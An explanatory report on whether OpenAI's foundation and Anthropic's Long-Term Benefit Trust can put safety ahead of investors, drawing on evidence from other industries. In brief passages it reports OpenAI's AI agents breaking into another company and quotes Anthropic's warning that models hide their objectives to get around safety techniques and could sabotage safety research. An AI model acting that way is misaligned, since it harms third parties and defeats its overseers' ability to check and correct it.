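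Investor ownership has improved safety elsewhere. UCLA Anderson Review describes 2020 research that found worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The companies no longer had to meet analysts' forecasts, and their owners wanted a clean record to show the next buyer. The effect may differ in nursing homes because frail patients have little chance of judging a home, whereas a corporate buyer can inspect a company's safety record.

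Nuclear power is another contrary case. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved while electricity output increased. Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents, because an incident can shut down a reactor and leave it with no electricity to sell.

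The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined one of the main safety measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns, and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies. The benefit became much smaller, and was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Even so, neither study found that the sales made reactors less safe.

### Competition for customers who want a lenient test

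In New York, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can do so by passing cars that should fail. The driver then avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer, while other people breathe the extra pollution. Failing a test made a driver 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

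*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect was slightly larger after controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

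Garages might also learn tricks from their neighbours, without any pressure from competition. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. It increased leniency most at new garages, which had few regular customers.

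The study's evidence of cheating is indirect, drawn from patterns in the pass rates, since nobody watched the tests. Fixed prices probably strengthened the effect because businesses couldn't attract customers by charging less.

Competition could also lower safety by driving careful companies out of business. A study of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon between 1989 and 2014 found that those with safe workplaces were more likely to close, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. However, Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that unsafe workplaces are expensive, at least for larger companies. An injury rate one standard deviation higher, which is a substantial difference, went with a 6.1% lower company value, although poor management could explain both.

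### What carries over to AI companies

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. The studies counted injuries, deaths and test results, which occur often enough to compare across thousands of workplaces, patients or cars, and most of the harm came in small amounts. The worst harms that people fear from AI would be rare and enormous, and there is no record of them to analyse. Rose needed 30 years of flights to get even an imprecise estimate for airline accidents. A 10% rise in workplace injuries doesn't show how much the same pressure would change the risk of a catastrophe.

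The older industries also had stronger checks. Airlines had to meet federal safety standards regardless of profit, and employers with many injuries paid more for insurance. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries where such costs were higher. AI companies face few comparable costs for taking a small risk of a very large disaster, so financial pressure could affect them more. Nuclear power is the closest of these industries to that kind of risk, and its record is reassuring. But reactor owners answered to a specialised safety regulator, and a safety problem often stopped their sales at once, whereas a dangerous flaw in an AI model may not interrupt sales.

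The incentives themselves carry over better to AI companies. A lack of cash is a more immediate concern for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which has large reserves and far smaller recent losses. But Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 exposes it to the kind of quarterly forecasts that Caskey and Ozel studied. The mining results suggest that ample funding wouldn't remove the pressure on either company, because fast-growing demand makes each week of delay more expensive.

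The garages are the nearest parallel to outside safety testing of AI. If a developer can choose its tester and switch to another after a bad result, the tester has a reason to be lenient, and the people most at risk have no part in the transaction.

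## Who can overrule profit at OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, each time to raise more money. The nonprofit still controls the company and can block the release of a model, but investors now own most of the business and no longer face a limit on what they can earn from it.

### From donations to capped profits

The founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also hoped to overtake Google, then the leading developer. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

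Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing power the research needed. OpenAI considered many other sources of money, including a cryptocurrency. Its lawyers later argued that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had registered one through his family office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk left in 2018. By the lawyers' account, he left after failing to win control of the planned company.

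In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board managed. Investors could earn returns only up to a cap, and any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity.

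### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Some investors considered suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

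The evidence is mixed on whether the episode was a victory of profit over safety, as people often describe it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board explained so little.

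The directors' weakness is clearer than their motives. They had the power to dismiss the chief executive but not to make the dismissal last, because OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the staff had other jobs available.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors soon made their money conditional on a new structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

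OpenAI had announced its plan in December 2024, saying that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. A new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer oversee the company building AGI.

OpenAI needed to satisfy two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began a review in October 2024, hired an investment bank to examine the finances, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

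In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Jennings's office credits this to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, while OpenAI describes nearly a year of constructive dialogue with them. The company completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors got ordinary shares and accepted that a nonprofit would still appoint the board. This suggests the limit on their returns had bothered them more than the nonprofit's control.

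The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees who opposed the restructuring.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No, directors would at best balance the two | Yes on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
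| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| What is its financial share? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Does it have a special right to govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

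The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return, it received the 26% stake and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so this would require a valuation of at least $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares does not fall.

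Critics disagree with OpenAI about whether this was a fair price. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit deserved more than half the company, because the old caps would have given it most of the gains if AGI made trillions. OpenAI points to the warrant, which also pays out if the company does extremely well. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not published the details of the final caps or the warrant.

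### What the foundation can do now

Only the foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.

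The Class N shares are separate from the foundation's 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still choose the board. New share issues therefore reduce the foundation's wealth relative to other owners without reducing its control.

Investors can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote. Shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on their stakes in October 2025, they would have needed Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds if the foundation was opposed. The foundation would also choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain still considers this power a weakness, because directors who put the mission first would know that investors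 could remove them.

The most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two.

Under this rule, directors can still consider money when it serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Like the mission guardian in the earlier example, they could approve an early release to stay ahead of a less careful rival or to pay for the next model.

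The rule's scope is also uncertain, since neither the memorandum nor the company's charter defines "safety and security" precisely. On other issues, directors go back to balancing competing interests. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission and the stricter rule does not clearly apply.

The foundation has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee these decisions. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, it gave the committee and the full board the power to delay a release, according to The Decoder. Under the memorandum, the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security decisions. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's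 powers more fully, but OpenAI has not published it.

The company has also promised to follow the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project is careful about safety and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

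### Who decides on a disputed release?

Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model. OpenAI's managers want to release theirs this week, but some of the safety staff think it needs another month of work. The decision would go through these stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, assesses whether the model has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
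2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's safety framework does not oblige him to follow the recommendation.
3. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can let the release proceed, ask for more information, demand safeguards or stop the release.
4. If the committee stops it, the company's directors cannot lawfully go ahead without its approval. Investors cannot order a release either.
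5. The foundation's full board could try to get around the committee by changing its members or its powers. It must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to those powers.
6. An attorney general could take the foundation to court for putting investors ahead of the mission.

The safety staff are in a much weaker position if the committee sides with the managers. They cannot appeal to shareholders, and the public cannot sue under the memorandum. The foundation's board could step in, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. If it did not, only an attorney general could enforce the foundation's duties on the public's behalf.

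The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence that the nonprofit can affect a release in practice. But the testimony leaves open how long the delays lasted and how much they hurt the company, so they may have been minor enough for it to accept easily.

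OpenAI has delayed work on its strongest models since then. It slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay that hurts it competitively, but weaker evidence that the foundation could impose one on managers who opposed it.

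A veto over one model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, staff had to choose between Altman and the board. Delaying a model by a month would not force that choice, and few staff would be likely to resign over it. The committee would be in a harder position if it blocked a model for a year while OpenAI was running short of money.

### How independent is the foundation?

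In October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also served on the company's board. The exception was Kolter. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together.

Directors who serve on both boards have conflicting duties. As foundation directors they must serve the mission, but as company directors they must also consider investors, except on safety and security. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain argues that if the foundation's directors were mainly loyal to the company, the foundation's power to choose the company's board would protect them from investors but do little for the public. The group cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit as a defence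 against a takeover by Musk.

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. OpenAI met this condition on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a research nonprofit and advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

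Christiano has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). But nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so he and Kolter could easily lose a vote of the full board. They have more influence on the committee. It had four members in 2024, so if the others have not changed, Christiano's arrival makes five, and he and Kolter hold two of the seats.

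Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Most of the company's board must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run financial companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Customers have a reason to care about safety, since they also suffer if the product is unsafe, but they may not want to delay a model they plan to use.

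The foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI's value. It depends on its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, to pay for its grants. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The warrant strengthens this incentive because it pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI presents the link between the company's value and the foundation's resources as an advantage. That is true for the foundation's charitable work, but the link also gives the foundation, which must ignore investors' returns, a reason to want what investors want.

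The committee may also lack the means to check what managers tell it. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." The safety researchers do work at the company, but Taylor's description left out the foundation's most important power over it.

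### What critics get right and wrong

A year after the restructuring, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which concludes that the foundation met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It counts the overlapping directors correctly. It calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step, which is harsh because the appointment was a condition that OpenAI met seven weeks early.

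Contrary to another claim in the report card, the memorandum does not require the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. It does require the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and it lets the foundation's board settle any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee lacks staff, that may be because the foundation has not asked for enough.

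Another complaint is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The nonprofit's tax return for 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The tax return for 2024, which OpenAI filed around the time of the restructuring, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity."

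The legal effect was much smaller than the report card implies. The 2018 Charter already used the shorter wording, and the memorandum kept the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI also accepted a new rule that puts the mission ahead of investors' interests on safety issues. The change in the tax return may still reflect how the company now sees itself, since a business with ordinary shareholders could hardly claim to be free of the need for financial returns. But the timing alone cannot show that OpenAI cares less about safety.

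A simpler test is whether OpenAI keeps its promises to the attorneys general. It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which goes beyond what Delaware requires of other public benefit corporations. By early September 2026 it had not published one, but it still had almost two months to do so. Not For Private Gain reviewed about 20 commitments and judged that OpenAI was complying, or probably complying, with most of them. The group doubted OpenAI's compliance with several, including the mission-only rule, but could not see enough of the company's decisions to establish a breach.

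OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's arrangement the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The claim is plausible if it refers to formal powers over safety, since Google, Meta and Microsoft have no outside body that can halt a model for the sake of a mission. It is harder to defend as a comparison with OpenAI's past, when the mission came first in every decision.

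The attorneys general have powers beyond reading reports. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety." The suit relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, which also applies to companies without a nonprofit parent. OpenAI has called the break-in a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards.

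### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had "stolen a charity" by turning it into a business. He wanted the court to order more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for his donations, that the foundation still controlled the business, and that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI.

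The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for a claim that someone has misused charitable assets and two years for a claim of unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at another's expense. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

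The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found that the claims had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The trial still produced evidence on both sides. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created enormous value for the nonprofit. But Musk's complaint was that the founders had changed the charity's purpose, which they could have done even while making it richer.

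Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because when he learned of the alleged wrongdoing is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. By August 2026 she had not issued the separate final judgment he had requested so that he could appeal immediately. She had also not yet decided his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, or OpenAI's claims against him, and had sent the whole dispute to mediation.

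The ruling removed the most immediate threat to the new structure. It did not approve that structure, and it did not stop the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, from enforcing the conditions they had negotiated.

### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI filed to list on the stock market in June 2026 but now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the listing in the first half of that year. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has about $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, so it will probably need public investors' money as well as private funding.

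A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control. The Class N shares would keep their powers however many ordinary shares OpenAI sold, unless the foundation agreed to give up or weaken those powers. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but would have no veto under the memorandum. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

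Public investors may see the same powers as a risk. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to make OpenAI explain how the foundation could act against shareholders' financial interests. Investors who buy shares after such a disclosure will find it harder to complain when the committee delays a model.

Shareholders could still show their displeasure by selling. A lower share price would reduce the value of the foundation's own stake, make new funding more expensive and cut the pay of employees who receive shares. A listed OpenAI would also face quarterly profit forecasts, which were associated with higher injury rates in other industries. On a question of safety, the directors could ignore all this, and the mission-only rule would require them to ignore shareholders' losses, but they would still need enough money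 and staff to build the next model.

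## Can Anthropic's trust protect its mission from its shareholders?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it already has public investors, which OpenAI expects to gain in 2027. These investors have very little say over the company, because its seven founders can outvote them on ordinary questions and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. For now, the trust therefore matters mainly as a check on the founders, but its powers over them are limited.

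Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter while he worked there, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic created the trust in 2023. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whose power to elect directors would grow in stages. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026).

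The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calling this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Other members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

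Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an early trustee. None of the four current members named above made their career in AI safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. That may suit its main job, choosing directors, but would make it harder for the trustees to challenge the founders on a technical question.

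### Who votes on what

Anthropic set out its voting rules in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It released the prospectus on October 26, 2026, and later amended it. The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One vote per share on general matters; 49.9% of the total | Yes |
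| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | General matters; a single share with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |

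General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The weight of the Class F share adjusts automatically, so it will still carry 50.1% of the votes on these matters if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Each founder also owns Class A shares that carry another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together, the seven founders can therefore cast about 61% of the votes on general matters, roughly the share that Mark Zuckerberg holds at Meta.

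However, the founders can direct the Class F share only if at least four of them agree, since each has one vote in Founder LLC, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot form a majority, the other shareholders would decide, because the share generally follows the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if 70% of Class A votes supported a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would support it too.

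Anthropic added the founders' share late: the first confidential draft of its prospectus had no such share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Under that draft, outside investors would have had much more influence over the remaining board seats. The new share shut them out, but it also strengthened the founders' position against the trust.

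Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares. If they sell them to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain votes. According to Mowshowitz, the employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares staff have pledged to charity. This gives the most weight to employees who have given up part of their own gains. They may therefore care less about the share price, but they also work for the founders.

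### Three directors or four?

The trust's Class T share covers four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, so Anthropic can say that the trust elects a majority. Most accounts say that the trust elects all four of these directors, while others say that it elects three, plus a fourth, because one of the four also needs a committee's consent.

This detail could decide a close vote, because the trust can be sure of only three seats if someone else can reject its choice for the fourth, and three directors cannot outvote the other four. When Anthropic announced the trust's majority in April 2026, it had publicly identified only three of the trust's appointees: Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. R&D World noted that a majority implied a fourth, unnamed appointee.

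The directors whom the trustees choose also have closer financial ties to Anthropic than the trustees do. Hastings holds 9,410 share units, worth somewhat less than $1 million at the offer price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. These are small sums for a billionaire, and the fund's gains would go to charity. But the rule against owning stock applies only to the trustees, even though the directors make the decisions.

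### When founder control ends

The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The share could therefore survive for about a year and a half after the fifth of the seven founders left. The founders' control can also end in other ways, such as if they dissolve Founder LLC.

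The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, but the trust keeps its seats. Class A shareholders would then elect the other directors and decide general matters, so the company would rely mainly on the trust to protect its mission from investors.

Anthropic has also prepared to divide its board for that period into three groups with overlapping three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors could then replace only about a third of the directors at each annual election, which makes a hostile takeover slower and less attractive. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders.

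### Who can change the trust's powers?

Outsiders have disagreed about this since 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post based on the company's charter, concluded nearly the opposite. It interpreted the charter to mean that the Class T share lasts until the trust gives it up, and that Anthropic cannot take away the trust's powers before then.

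The law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, side with the first view in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They write that a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it chose, a power they call a "kill switch". The two readings could be compatible if this power comes from the separate agreement that governs the trust, because the charter would then contain only some of the relevant rules.

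Fried and Reiter wrote before the prospectus appeared, and the new share classes seem to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees support them. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Public investors who dislike the trust would therefore need the founders' help to remove it, and the founders would need the employees' support.

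### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn billions of dollars. The founders want to sell it, but the trustees think it is too dangerous.

The trustees can advise against the release, since their role includes advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, but the founders don't have to listen. The trust does not run the company or set its strategy, and it cannot dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either.

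The trust can act only through the board. It could try to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with people willing to withhold the model. A board can overrule a chief executive and dismiss one who refuses to comply, so four determined directors could stop the release.

Those directors could not simply follow the trust's wishes. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to balance the mission against other interests, even on questions of safety. Delaware's lenient standard would probably protect them whether they withheld the model or released it.

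The founders could not remove the trust's directors in an ordinary vote, even with 61% of the votes. But the founders choose the other three directors, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, sit on the board. If the director in the trust's fourth seat agreed with the founders, the board would approve the release by four votes to three.

The founders would also have an advantage in timing. They run the company, know the model far better than the trustees do, and could release it faster than the trust could find and elect new directors. If the dispute dragged on, they could ask employees to help them change the trust's powers.

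The founders could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. Leaving would hurt the founders too, since the departure of five founders would probably start the countdown to the end of their voting control. But it would put the trust in the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, with legal authority over a company that could not operate.

After that crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen. The trust had elected only one director at the time. Her view is more convincing now that the trust's appointees hold a majority, although the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors before anyone lost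 their job.

Anthropic's prospectus also does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, Stokel-Walker found, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a written right to halt a release, whereas a dispute over a release at Anthropic might begin with disagreement about who decides.

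The structure works much better when the founders want to withhold a model and public shareholders object. The shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board or win an ordinary vote. They can sell their shares or sue, though a lawsuit would probably fail.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors about this loss of control. In the copy of the filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company says its structure may produce decisions that are financially harmful, even in the long run, and that pursuing its public benefit purpose could mean delaying or abandoning business opportunities.

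It also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. Several of these risks concern the company's own use of Claude:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors.
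- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. Anthropic may therefore become less able to measure whether a model's goals match what its developers intended.
- A catastrophe could cause more damage than the entire insurance industry is able to cover.

The insurance warning supports the earlier argument that a company has too little reason to prevent disasters it could never pay for.

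Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to list. Mowshowitz thinks they play the danger down, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. The two are using different standards. The warnings are extreme compared with those of listed companies, but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

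The warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice revenue for safety, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The prospectus also contains evidence to the contrary. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. It is willing to bring in outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

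Investors did not seem to mind the warnings or the lack of votes, since the company was worth over $2 trillion when trading began. They had little experience with public benefit corporations this large. The next-largest on the US stock market is the software company Veeva Systems, worth about $40 billion, according to *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*.

### Can a mission guardian do too much?

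Legal scholars disagree about how a mission guardian is likely to fail. Most critics expect it to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and lose nothing if they make a bad decision. A reckless guardian could hurt both investors and the mission.

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

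In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers organised boycotts, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. According to Fortune (2026), seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever. An activist investor intervened, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

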